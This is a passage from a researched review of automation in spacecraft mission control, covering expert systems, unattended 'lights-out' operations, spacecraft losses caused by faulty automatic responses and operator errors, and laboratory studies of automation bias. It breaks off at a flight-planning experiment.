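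CLEAR, the Communications Link Expert Assistance Resource, was Goddard's first expert system in a working satellite control centre. It monitored the link between COBE, a satellite that studied radiation left over from the early universe, and the relay satellites that passed COBE's data to the ground. According to Hughes, in *Utilizing Expert Systems for Satellite Monitoring and Control*, CLEAR used about 160 rules to check more than 100 readings and could identify about 70 problems, such as a weak signal or a ground station set to the wrong power mode.

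CLEAR listed the problems it found in order of seriousness and suggested what to do. An analyst who selected a problem saw a detailed explanation of how the program had reached its conclusion. CLEAR could not correct anything itself. The analyst decided what to do and carried it out from a workstation or by speaking to the centre that controlled the relay network.

COBE behaved slightly differently in orbit than its designers had expected. The analysts adjusted quickly, but Hughes reports that ground monitoring software required complex modifications. CLEAR's rules were easier to change, and the program gave consistent help once someone had changed them. This is an advantage of keeping rules separate from the rest of the code. The episode is also a small example of brittleness in daily use, because the analysts had to handle the new behaviour before the program could.

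Turning the analysts' knowledge into rules was time-consuming but fairly straightforward. Most of the development time went into other work, especially connecting CLEAR to the telemetry and the display. Goddard then built GenSAA, the Generic Spacecraft Analyst Assistant, so analysts could create rules and displays themselves by selecting items on a screen. *The Generic Spacecraft Analyst Assistant (GenSAA)* explains that satellites were becoming more complex and sending data faster, and that analysts were close to the limit of what they could take in.

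### From advice to commands

GenSAA monitored satellites, and its extension GenIE, the Generic Inferential Executor, could also send them commands. *Spacecraft control center automation using the generic inferential executor (GENIE)* describes templates that copy what a flight team does during a pass, when the satellite is in contact with the ground. The tasks form a flowchart, with time limits on the decisions and other checks running in the background. A simple script might wait for telemetry, check the battery, command the satellite to play back its recorded data and confirm that the data had arrived.

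Once software could run a pass, managers could leave the control room empty at night, an arrangement known as "lights out". For their 2001 conference paper, *Alternative Approaches to Mission Control Automation at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center*, Cooter, Davis and colleagues interviewed the flight teams of nine missions. The table below covers seven of those missions. "Stored commands" are lists of instructions that a satellite receives in advance and carries out later.

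| Mission | Software | Periods without staff | Staff before and after | Work that people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma Ray Observatory | GenSAA and GenIE | Some shifts | 22, then 7 | Planning and sending stored commands |
| RXTE, an X-ray observatory | GenSAA and GenIE | 8 hours a day | 15, then 7 | Planning |
| IMAGE, which studied the space around Earth | Scripts | All but the day shift | 8 at launch, then 2.5 | Checking and sending stored commands, booking antennas, reviewing trends |
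| Landsat 7, which photographed Earth | Scripts | Night and other off-shifts | No figure | All commands and planning |
| WIRE and FAST, two small science satellites | Scripts | About three months each | No figure | Planning |
| Terra, which observed Earth | No working automation | None | Four operators at all hours | Nearly everything |

The staff cuts are large, but automation may not account for all of them. The figure of eight for IMAGE was for launch operations, when a mission usually needs extra people. Funding cuts forced the Gamma Ray Observatory to automate, so it might have lost some staff even if the software had worked less well. Hubble's managers later cut its operations staff by 75 percent, but they merged and cross-trained separate teams while automating the routine work.

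Within five months of its launch in March 2000, the IMAGE satellite was running without staff outside the day shift, using ordinary scripts instead of an expert system. Each rule in the scripts led to a single action. The software checked which blocks of data had arrived and commanded the satellite to resend any that were missing. IMAGE had no propulsion and was simple to plan for, and its scientists could tolerate losing some data. Cooter and colleagues concluded that scripts were enough for simple missions but that complex ones needed rules or models of the spacecraft's state. They also found that success depended on involving the flight team early, whatever the software.

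### Calling someone in

NASA's *SMOC Lights-Out Operations Requirements*, written for IMAGE, allowed the unattended software to send only non-critical commands, at times staff had arranged. If the software detected a hazard, it had to page the flight team. Several Goddard missions used SERS to send these pages. *The Spacecraft Emergency Response System (SERS) for Autonomous Mission Operations* describes missions cutting their staffed hours from around the clock to eight hours a day, five days a week, and warns that a mission's survival could depend on proper notification in an emergency.

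None of the nine missions let software send commands in response to an anomaly, even a routine one. GenIE could therefore do a lot on its own while a pass went as planned, but very little when something broke. Although nobody watched these shifts, people had already approved almost everything the software could do. If a fault could not wait for an engineer to arrive, the satellite had to rely on its own fault protection.

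Either brittleness or concern about responsibility could explain this division of work, but RXTE provides more specific evidence of what influenced the decision. One of the satellite's solar arrays had cracked during deployment, and too much direct sunlight could have ended the mission. The ground software could run without staff, but the team kept people there 16 hours a day so that someone could respond quickly. The controllers used the time automation saved to take over mission planning.

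The software that covered Landsat 7's off-shifts set up each contact, checked the telemetry and the control centre's own computers, and paged an operator if any value looked wrong. It sent no commands to the satellite, so an error could cause a missed alarm or an unnecessary trip to work, but not a harmful command.

Terra's planners had wanted a highly automated ground system, but a year before launch it became clear that the system would not work, and they had to find a replacement quickly. Terra had four instruments and needed detailed planning. Even after launch, its operators had to use separate programs to control the satellite and to arrange contact through the relay network. Connecting systems had also taken much of the effort on CLEAR, so at least some obstacles to unattended operation were unrelated to how well a program reasoned.

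Cooter and colleagues do not report how many anomalies occurred during unstaffed shifts or how many pages failed to bring someone in time, so their interviews provide much better evidence of the savings than of the risk. Three months without staff, as on WIRE and FAST, is long enough to show that software can handle routine operations, but few or no serious faults may occur in that time.

### Fewer people at the Space Station's consoles

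NASA kept a staffed control room for the International Space Station but wanted to run it with fewer people. *Intelligent Systems Technologies for Ops*, by Smith and Korsmeyer, describes work from 2006 onwards by engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Johnson Space Center. The engineers said they aimed to help flight controllers do a better job rather than replace them. The builders of the Real Time Data System had said much the same two decades earlier.

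One of their programs, AMISS, was a detector trained on normal telemetry. Engineers tried it on old recordings from the gyroscopes that help orient the Station. In some recordings, it detected signs of trouble several hours before Mission Control's existing systems had. That lead was much longer than the Shuttle workstations' few seconds, and too long to be explained by faster data. However, the engineers chose the recordings knowing that some contained serious failures, so this was a weaker test than live use. NASA then put AMISS on the controllers' consoles and added routines to identify some common faults, but the controllers remained responsible for diagnosis and recovery.

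The program that eliminated a separate console position handled more routine work. An officer in a support room transferred files to and from the Station, copied them to other staff and kept a log. Engineers simulated the officer's working day to find out where the time went, then automated so much of the work that NASA could merge the job with another. A misplaced file can cause trouble, but people can usually find it or send it again.

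European controllers were using the same kind of automation differently. ESA's *Kitchen pantry operations* (2016) points out that an agency can use ground automation and remote monitoring to leave a control room empty, or to let the same number of people watch more spacecraft. The tools it describes let people and software write to the same log, and email engineers about anything noteworthy. Either option saves money, but having people watch more spacecraft keeps someone in the control room when one fails.

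### Empty control rooms in the 2020s

Unattended operation has gone further on the German communications satellite Heinrich Hertz, launched in July 2023, than on the Goddard missions of 2001. *Lights-Out* (Böcker, Biggins and Schmeing, 2025) describes a control centre staffed only during office hours, Monday to Friday, and empty for about three-quarters of the week. The satellite carries communications for the German armed forces as well as scientific experiments. The team returns to manual control for launch and critical manoeuvres.

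*Heinrich Hertz Lights Out Geostationary Operations* (Beer, Biggins and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how the ground software can respond to an anomaly outside office hours by sending commands. The satellite first tries to solve the problem on board. If it cannot, the ground software compares the resulting event with filters that the operators have written, which can combine several conditions with "and" and "or". A match can trigger a command, a longer automated procedure, a message to the person on call, or a combination of these. The software can react within 60 seconds, partly because the satellite stays above the same part of Earth and is normally in constant contact.

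If an electronics unit gets too hot, one filter could start a procedure that switches to a backup unit while another pages an engineer. This response would be level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs people. Goddard's missions at the turn of the century would only have paged the engineer.

These filters are still if-then rules. To choose the responses, engineers need an analysis of how each part of the satellite and ground system could fail and what would happen next. They can revise the responses as the mission develops. A fault that matches no filter triggers no response on the ground, although a broad filter can at least trigger a call to someone when the specific problem is unknown.

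The on-call operator can view unrestricted telemetry from home, but not military data. The first message gives only the seriousness of the event. For security reasons, the operator cannot send commands directly and can only request tasks from a list prepared in advance. In an unfamiliar emergency, the operator could therefore understand the problem but still have to go to the control centre to fix it.

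Cost is again the main motive. Beer and colleagues cite the expense of continuous shifts and the difficulty of depending on highly trained staff. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each, even without holidays. A fleet can spread that cost over many satellites, so the cost per satellite is highest for an operator with only one. Operators of large telecommunications fleets have typically kept at least two people on shift, even where the procedures run automatically. If cost alone decided the matter and large fleets had the most to save, one might expect them to run unattended.

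Beer and colleagues work for companies that built and run the system, and they describe what it is set up to do but not how many faults it has handled or missed. Heinrich Hertz is good evidence that a government was willing to accept automatic responses to listed faults on a valuable satellite, but it does not yet provide a measured failure rate.

Germany's space agency has extended automation to other satellites. *Automated Ground Segment Operations with EnMAP* (Hoffmann, Zimmermann and Harder, 2025) describes its use on EnMAP, an Earth-observation satellite launched in 2022. For EDRS-C, a satellite that relays data from other spacecraft, engineers first automated payload operations, while human operators still carried out the manoeuvres that kept the satellite in position. *Flying a satellite by a robot* (Scharringhausen, Lautenschütz and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experience of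 automating those manoeuvres too. EDRS-C has to stay within a sector 0.05 degrees wide, half the usual size, so it must manoeuvre more often than most satellites of its kind.

The manoeuvres are worth automating because they are repeated often, which also gives engineers many chances to find mistakes in the procedure. But automation means that people spend less time following the satellite's normal behaviour. When the German control centre planned automated operations for a relay payload, its engineers expected that understanding a complex situation after something had gone wrong would be one of the biggest challenges. An engineer called from home has not watched the manoeuvre and has to work out from the automatic report what the satellite was doing when the fault appeared.

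## Records of spacecraft faults and losses

How often an operator has to call that engineer depends on how often spacecraft go wrong in ways nobody planned for. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues counted the faults on NASA's crewed missions. Apollo's 11 crewed flights had 362 anomalies, or about 33 each. The International Space Station had 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 18 (about one a year) were failures in the station's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis.

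The two counts don't show that spacecraft became more reliable, because the Apollo figure is a total and the station figure leaves out everything below high priority. Neither count shows how many faults were surprises, but Keyser estimated that about 20 percent of Apollo's problems had no documented response. If that share applied to the 362 anomalies, flight teams met about 72 problems without a prepared answer, or six or seven per flight. Keyser may have counted problems differently, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

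According to McTigue and colleagues, NASA has more than 80 experts in 22 disciplines ready to respond immediately when something fails on the space station. Together they have over 600 years of experience at their consoles, and they often work with data that the astronauts on board cannot see. A Mars crew would have about four people.

McTigue and colleagues argue that AI cannot simply reproduce that experience on board, and that people adapt to new problems better than existing technology does. They recommend software that monitors data, recognises patterns and suggests useful documents, leaving the rest to the crew. Their judgement is informed by interviews with astronauts and flight controllers and by watching NASA's engineers at work. But they didn't compare people and software on the same faults, and the software has improved since they wrote.

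### Ten percent in 30 days

NASA researchers estimated that a crewed mission has a more than 10 percent chance of an unanticipated major malfunction in 30 days. They based the estimate on records of long missions in low Earth orbit and of flights to the Moon (cited in Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024, *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles*).

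A round trip to Mars could take about 900 days, or 30 periods of 30 days. If the chance of a major unexpected malfunction is 10 percent in each period, the chance of completing the trip without one is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore about 96 percent, and the crew should expect about three.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same throughout the trip, that the periods are independent, and that all ships are equally likely to fail. In practice, new equipment may fail early, old equipment may wear out, and a ship may be more at risk during a landing than while coasting. Ships may also differ from one another. If half of them had a design flaw that gave them a 20 percent chance of a malfunction every 30 days, and the other half had no chance of one, the average in the first 30 days would still be 10 percent, but only about half of the ships would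 ever have a malfunction, however long they flew.

The station's record offers a rough check on the 10 percent estimate. It had 18 urgent failures in 18 years, which implies about an 8 percent chance of at least one in 30 days and a 91 percent chance in 900 days. The agreement may be partly luck, because an urgent failure isn't necessarily an unanticipated one and a Mars ship would be a different machine. Still, even at 2 percent every 30 days, the chance of an unanticipated failure over the whole trip would be about 45 percent, so planners would have to cut the risk a long way to make one unlikely.

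These figures do not measure the chance of losing a crew. The station has survived all 18 of its urgent failures, with a large team on the ground to help.

### A cooling loop that stayed cold

A cooling failure on the station shows what that team does. Two external loops of ammonia carry heat away from the station's equipment. According to Wu and colleagues, software shut down the pump in Loop A on 11 December 2013 because the loop had become too cold to operate safely. Six alarms sounded within a minute, and more than 30 followed in the next half hour.

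Loop B could not carry all the heat, so equipment might soon overheat. But if Loop A stayed too cold, it might freeze and break a heat exchanger, letting toxic ammonia into the cabin. Controllers told the crew to carry on with the day's work and dealt with the failure from Houston.

The table below lists what they did. The last column gives a judgement of which steps an expert system's rules could have covered beforehand.

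| Step | What happened | Could rules have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | Software did it automatically | Yes, a rule already did |
| Find the alarm that mattered | Controllers sorted through the alarms | Partly, if engineers had worked out which alarms this failure would set off |
| Restart the pump | Controllers followed a procedure within minutes | Yes |
| Protect the equipment | Controllers used documents on temperature limits to choose what to move to Loop B and what to switch off | Mostly |
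| Find out why the restarted loop was still too cold | Controllers moved a flow valve to different positions and studied the response | Only if somebody had foreseen this fault |
| Get the loop working again | Over seven days, the team tried heaters, other valves and switching the pump off and on | Rules could list things to try, but not judge whether each was safe on a loop that nobody understood |
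| Replace the pump | Astronauts did it on a spacewalk | Rules could hold the steps, but people had to decide whether to risk the spacewalk |

Most of the work that rules could have covered came in the first minutes, and most of the work that required new solutions came over the following hours and days. That timing would suit a ship near Mars. With signals taking 20 minutes each way, the crew or the software would have to restart the pump and protect the equipment alone, but controllers on Earth could still help with the investigation, though slowly. If they had to see the result of each valve test before choosing the next, signal travel would add ten hours to a series of 15 tests.

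A failure in the station's oxygen generator in July 2010 was harder to divide this way. Controllers decided to replace a faulty part and first had the crew prepare to flush the water loop. During the flush, the generator unexpectedly shut down, and several attempts to restart it failed. Engineers later found that the flush had produced unusual sensor values, which caused a calculation error that shut the generator down. A protective response designed for normal operation had interrupted the repair. The engineers judged the error unlikely to recur, and the crew replaced the part successfully.

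### Automatic responses that caused harm

The oxygen generator's shutdown caused a delay. Automatic responses helped end the missions of three robotic spacecraft. None of the three used an expert system for these responses, but a fixed response to a listed condition is an if-then rule, so these cases are useful evidence of what happens when rules run unattended.

NASA launched Lewis, a small Earth-observation satellite, on 23 August 1997. Its safe mode was supposed to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) explains why it failed. The safe mode relied on a single gyroscope, which could not measure rotation around the axis that pointed at the Sun. A small imbalance, perhaps between the thrusters, started the satellite turning around that axis. The rotation then spread to an axis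 the gyroscope could measure, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to stop it.

Another rule switched off any set of thrusters that fired too often. That would be sensible for a faulty thruster, but on Lewis it disabled the main set and then the backup set, leaving the satellite with no control. Its solar panels turned edge-on to the Sun and the battery ran down.

Engineers had simulated the safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours, and it had passed. But they had adapted the simulation from one for a simpler satellite and left out thruster imbalance. They had also simulated the higher orbit planned for later in the mission, where drag was lower. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes.

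To save money, the company running the Lewis satellite had only one crew. On 25 August the crew found the satellite out of control with its battery partly drained, restored it to safe mode, watched it for four hours and went off to rest. The fatal spin began while nobody was at work, although a ground station was available. When the crew returned, the battery was 72 percent discharged. They had time to send only three thruster commands, and they addressed two of them incorrectly. An attentive operator on a second shift could probably have helped by seeing the spin earlier and preparing commands in less of a hurry.

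DART was a 2005 test of automatic rendezvous, unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name. It was designed with no means of receiving commands from the ground, so the people watching it could not intervene. The spacecraft was supposed to fly around an old satellite called MUBLCOM for a day. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes how it instead ran into the satellite after less than 11 hours.

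DART's problems began with a satellite-navigation receiver that measured its speed wrongly by about 0.6 metres per second. When the software's estimate of DART's position differed too much from the measured position, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's readings. These included the wrong speed, so the new estimate soon drifted too. The software reset about every three minutes throughout the mission, and the thrusters wasted fuel correcting course errors that existed only in the software's estimates.

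According to its specification, the software should have coped with a speed error of up to 2 metres per second, more than three times the actual error. It couldn't, partly because engineers had changed a setting shortly before launch without testing the change properly. Their simulations had also assumed that the receiver measured speed perfectly.

DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind MUBLCOM before its close-range sensor would start measuring distance. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than 2 metres. It kept flying towards MUBLCOM with accurate data on direction but not on distance. A separate collision-avoidance function came on 83 seconds before DART hit MUBLCOM, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of impact, it calculated that DART was 130 metres away and retreating.

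Controllers didn't know about the collision when it happened, so they might not have seen it coming even with a working command link. But they had noticed the navigation problem and the high fuel use, which would have been good reason to stop the approach beforehand. NASA also found that the engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it kept working badly. The software was clearly brittle, because it had no suitable response to a small error outside the list of faults.

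Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, was a much larger loss. Japan's space agency, JAXA, had spent ¥31 billion on it, according to Scientific American. JAXA's own account, the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), begins with a routine turn towards a new target early on 26 March 2016.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which build up small errors, and corrected them with a camera that recognised stars. After each turn, the software was designed to start with a large estimate of the gyroscope error and use the star camera's readings to reduce it. After one turn, the camera detected stars but then briefly lost track of them, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore treated the satellite as rotating when it was stationary, and the attempted correction set it turning.

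The star camera soon recovered and gave the true direction. By then its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree, and engineers had programmed the software to ignore any reading that far off because the camera was sometimes noisy. Like the range checks on Shuttle telemetry, this rule could reject true readings as well as false ones. Hitomi also had a Sun sensor that could have exposed the mistake, but the software did not use it to determine the satellite's orientation.

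Hitomi turned slowly for about six hours while its reaction wheels, which control its direction by spinning, built up momentum. When they reached their limit, a condition the designers had planned for, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Because of an ordinary mistake in their settings, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and an extended part of its telescope broke off. Spaceflight101's *Chain of onboard Failures responsible for sending Hitomi Observatory into Deathly Tumble* reports that the settings did not match the satellite's configuration at the time.

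People on the ground could have noticed the problem during any of three passes Hitomi made over ground stations, each lasting 12 or 13 minutes. The first began more than four hours before the satellite switched to thrusters, and the last ended only minutes before. During all three, telemetry showed that the satellite was facing the wrong way and that some parts were hotter or colder than they should have been.

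An operator who had identified the false estimate could have corrected it, but one who saw only that Hitomi was in trouble might reasonably have ordered it into the thruster safe mode and destroyed it sooner. JAXA adds that the designers had let the software ignore the star camera partly because they expected people on the ground to deal with any problem. Someone on the ground would have had to understand the fault during one of a few short passes.

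### Operators who caused harm

Human control does not always prevent failures either. SOHO, a joint European and American solar observatory, had worked well for two years when controllers lost contact with it in June 1998. NASA/ESA (1998) found nothing wrong with the spacecraft before the ground team's mistakes.

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. Safe mode used gyroscope A for control, a fault detector used B, and the main computer normally used C. The ground team had changed a stored list of commands so that it switched A off to reduce wear, but left out the command that would let safe mode switch A back on. An error in another list made B read 20 times the true roll rate. On the evening of 24 June, B's reading put SOHO into safe mode.

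The team corrected gyroscope B but did not notice that gyroscope A was not running. As they began the recovery, the computer used A to control the roll. It corrected A's reading for the drift that a running gyroscope would have had, and so calculated a roll that was not happening. The thrusters fired to cancel it and set SOHO rolling. Gyroscope B correctly detected this roll, which triggered safe mode a second time.

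The team now had one gyroscope that showed no roll and another, B, that did. They decided that B was broken and switched it off. With the fault detector gone, the thrusters went on increasing the roll, and the team lost contact about five and a half hours after the first alarm. The trained SOHO team had rejected a working sensor on a real spacecraft, much as Georgeff and Ingrand's program could have discarded the healthy one of two disagreeing pressure sensors.

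NASA/ESA concluded that the team could have prevented the loss at any time during those hours by checking whether gyroscope A was spinning, as their instructions required. Safe mode was designed to give them at least 48 hours to investigate, but they started the recovery about two hours after the first alarm. They were trying to complete a tightly packed schedule that nobody had attempted before, and one of the few experts present was also handling a request from an instrument's scientists.

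A very simple expert system with a rule such as "IF gyroscope A is off, THEN do not start the recovery" might have saved SOHO. But a team that skipped a written instruction might also have dismissed a warning on a screen, so the program would have been more useful if it could block the command until somebody had checked. That would reverse the usual arrangement, in which people can veto the software.

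People also did much of the work of recovering SOHO. By the end of August, engineers were making good progress in returning it to normal, according to ESA's *Recovery of SOHO spacecraft continues successfully as Investigation Board releases final report* (1998).

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 through a mixture of human and automatic errors. Months earlier, controllers had sent an update to the wrong place in the orbiter's memory. During a routine adjustment, the bad data drove a solar panel against its stop. The orbiter's safety response then turned a battery towards the Sun, where it overheated, and both batteries ran down. The same update had also made the antenna point the wrong way, so controllers could not see what was happening. Operators could have done little by then, but checking the update earlier could have helped.

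### Lunar Trailblazer in 2025

A more recent loss involved both faulty automatic responses and an unprepared team. NASA launched Lunar Trailblazer, a small orbiter intended to map water on the Moon, on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. NPR (2026) put its cost at $72 million and reported that software had pointed its solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun.

The panels were only part of the problem. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) blames them in combination with "many erroneous on-board fault management actions", and concludes that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults with enough time. The main ones affected each other:

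- Engineers had set a voltage limit too low, so the fault protection responded four times to an excess voltage that did not exist.
- That response should have stopped the commands that safe mode was running. A bug let them continue, and two sets of commands for the solar panels collided and made the computer restart.
- The team corrected the direction of the panels, but not in the memory that survives a restart. Each reset turned them away from the Sun again.
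- After some resets the radio came back with the wrong settings. For four hours the team could detect its signal but could not send commands, although they had the corrections ready.

When the radio finally came back with the right settings, the spacecraft lost power within five minutes.

A larger, better-rested and more skilled team could have helped, but only before the radio stopped accepting commands. NASA found that a power specialist who looked at the battery readings before contact was lost would have recognised a serious problem. There was no formal anomaly team, and nobody was clearly in charge when anomalies occurred. Some people worked shifts of more than 24 hours, and students filled many of the console positions. Controllers from two of the organisations involved did not know the flight software well enough to deal with its faults.

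This case is better evidence of untested software than of brittleness. The fault protection failed because its limit was wrong, not because it met an unforeseen condition. A power specialist had worked out the correct value, but it never reached the software. A full test of the solar panels with the final flight software should have caught the pointing error, but nobody ran one. Engineers also hadn't examined what would happen when several of the stored command sequences ran at once. Testing cannot cover every unforeseen fault, but more of it would probably have fixed most of these problems.

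### Why the losses give no failure rate

Adding up these cases would not show whether software or people fail more often. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and accident reports contain only the number of failures. For example, if safe modes had caused five losses, the rate would be 5 percent if spacecraft had entered safe mode 100 times, but 0.05 percent if they had done so 10,000 times. SOHO alone had been through four such emergencies before the night it was lost, and none of them ended the mission.

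The record of human operators has the same problem. Investigators wrote a long report after SOHO's team switched off the wrong gyroscope, but nobody writes one when a controller notices a wrong setting and corrects it. The list of the station's 67 high-priority anomalies is more useful because it includes faults that people handled successfully, but it doesn't show how software would have handled them.

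Even the list of losses is incomplete. NASA decided that export restrictions prevented it from publishing the full DART report, so it released only an overview. NPR obtained the Lunar Trailblazer report through a freedom of information request. Companies and armed forces may have less reason to disclose their failures than a civilian agency does.

The failed missions are also an unusual group. Lewis, DART and Lunar Trailblazer were all low-budget projects on which NASA had knowingly accepted more risk, and all three flew with inadequate testing. Their failure rate would probably be too high for a crewed ship that had been tested for years, though it might be too low because a crewed ship has many more systems that can affect each other.

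Finally, almost any loss can be cited as evidence against either people or automation. People wrote Lewis's faulty safe mode and then left the spacecraft unattended overnight. SOHO's team made the decisive mistake, but a computer fired the thrusters. Investigators also look for causes in the organisation. When a large antenna in NASA's Deep Space Network turned too far in September 2025 and damaged itself, NASA asked its investigators to examine technical, organisational and cultural factors. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) describes an investigation of Boeing's 2024 crewed test flight that blamed NASA's leadership and culture along with failed hardware. An investigation this broad will usually find some human cause, even when software carried out the final action.

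A fair comparison would need a complete log, like the one for Mission Control's programs, of both automatic responses and people's decisions on similar faults.

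## Experiments on people working with fallible diagnostic aids

Nobody keeps such a log on real missions, but experimenters can produce a small one in a laboratory. They decide in advance when a program will be wrong, give it to some people and not to others, and record what everyone does. These experiments test an assumption behind decision support, that the person will catch the program's mistakes. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical "safety valve" for software whose designers could not anticipate every case.

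### When the adviser disappears

The experiment closest to spaceflight is by Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*. A simulated control system looked after a spacecraft's atmosphere by itself until something broke. The operator then had to find the fault and recover from it, with help from an expert system that reasoned from a model of the equipment. Lorenz and colleagues compared three levels of automation:

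- Low: a computerised guide helped the operator search for the fault.
- Medium: the expert system diagnosed the fault and advised on the recovery, which the operator carried out.
- High: the expert system diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery itself, subject to the operator's approval or veto.

In 10 percent of the trials the help failed completely, so the operator had to work without it.

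When the expert system worked, automation made diagnoses more accurate, helped operators identify faults faster and reduced the workload they reported. When it failed, fault identification slowed more at the medium level of automation than at the high one. This was surprising because a common view at the time was that a medium level was safest, since it kept people involved and in practice.

Lorenz and colleagues explain this by what the operators did while the automation was reliable. If an oxygen valve sticks, for example, an operator at the medium level reads the diagnosis and then spends the next minute working through the recovery steps. At the high level, the software does those steps, so the operator can spend that minute looking at tank levels and flow rates. The records of which readings operators looked at fit this explanation, since those at the high level used their free time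 to assess the fault. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a designer worried about people losing track of the situation need not always choose less automation, provided the display makes the relevant readings easy to find.

These trials provide useful evidence about taking over from a failed system, but the operators knew when the system was gone and never had to notice that a confident diagnosis was false.

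### When the diagnosis is wrong

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested that on a later version of the same simulator. They trained 56 engineering students for most of a 4.5-hour session, then tested them on the fault procedures. Nine kinds of fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, could occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. The students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected supply during the repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a radio check.

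The readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for only 10 seconds, so the experimenters knew which readings each student had opened before ordering a repair.

One group worked without a diagnostic aid throughout. The other three had one for three 40-minute periods, during which it diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Manzey and colleagues had warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

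| Group (14 students each) | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Longer than with any aid | 1 |
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 seconds | 6 |
| Diagnosis and a list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 |
| Diagnosis, and recovery by the software once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 |

Students with an aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly when it was right, compared with about 91 percent for students without one. But 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it when it was wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of examining the evidence properly. The differences between the three aided groups were small enough to be due to chance.

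Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had first opened every reading needed to expose it, so simple laziness doesn't explain most of these errors. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual, and seem to have looked at the numbers without taking in what they meant. A log showing that a controller opened the right screen before approving a command would therefore be weak evidence that the controller had checked the command.

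The results also cast doubt on the advantage that Lorenz and colleagues found for more automation. Students with the most automated aid spent less time checking its diagnoses than those with the simplest one, and skipped more of the steps needed to confirm the hardest faults. When all the groups worked without help again, they identified faults about equally well. However, the students whose software had carried out the recovery were slightly worse at keeping oxygen within limits than they had been at the start, while the other aided students had improved.

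This may be because the high level in the earlier experiment gave operators a fixed interval in which to veto the recovery, so they could check during that time without delaying anything. In the later experiment, the software waited for the student to confirm, so checking prolonged the alarm. Manzey and colleagues say that this difference in time pressure, along with strong practice effects, makes the 2002 result hard to interpret.

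*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined 18 experiments and found the more familiar pattern, in which more automation generally improved routine work but made people worse at coping when it failed. This decline was especially likely when the software chose actions rather than only interpreting data. The 2002 experiment is better read as evidence that good design can sometimes offset the decline, not that it usually will.

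### Following the computer against the instruments

The best-known measurements of automation bias come from a simpler task, used in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students flew a basic simulator for eight sessions of about eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

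The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction at six others. The experimenters had told its users that it could make both kinds of error, but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
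| 6 with a false instruction from the aid | 2.1 | Not applicable |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The total for students without the aid adds up only if the six false instructions, which they never received, count as correct.

Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is called an error of omission. Students who used the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent. Following a false instruction from the aid is an error of commission, and users did this about 65 percent of the time. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right.

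Always pressing the button the aid named would have scored 88, almost the same as the average student using it. Students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but made about five errors on events it had announced correctly. They clearly did better with the aid, but their own judgment added very little to its accuracy. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports a similar trade-off in a simulated air traffic task. People using an aid detected conflicts between aircraft more accurately than unaided people when the aid was right, but made more errors than unaided people when it was wrong.

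Skitka's students followed the program even though they underrated it. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Perhaps they followed it because the tracking task kept them busy and checking took effort.

Airline pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, although they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. In another experiment, 75 percent of crews with a checklist that sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25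 percent of those with a paper checklist.

Asking people afterwards may not reveal what went wrong. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in a simulator with a computerised cockpit sometimes remembered seeing expected signs that had never appeared.

### A poor route between two storms

Pressing buttons beside gauges leaves little room for judgement. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a harder job, rerouting aircraft around bad weather. The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each used one of three versions of a planning program:

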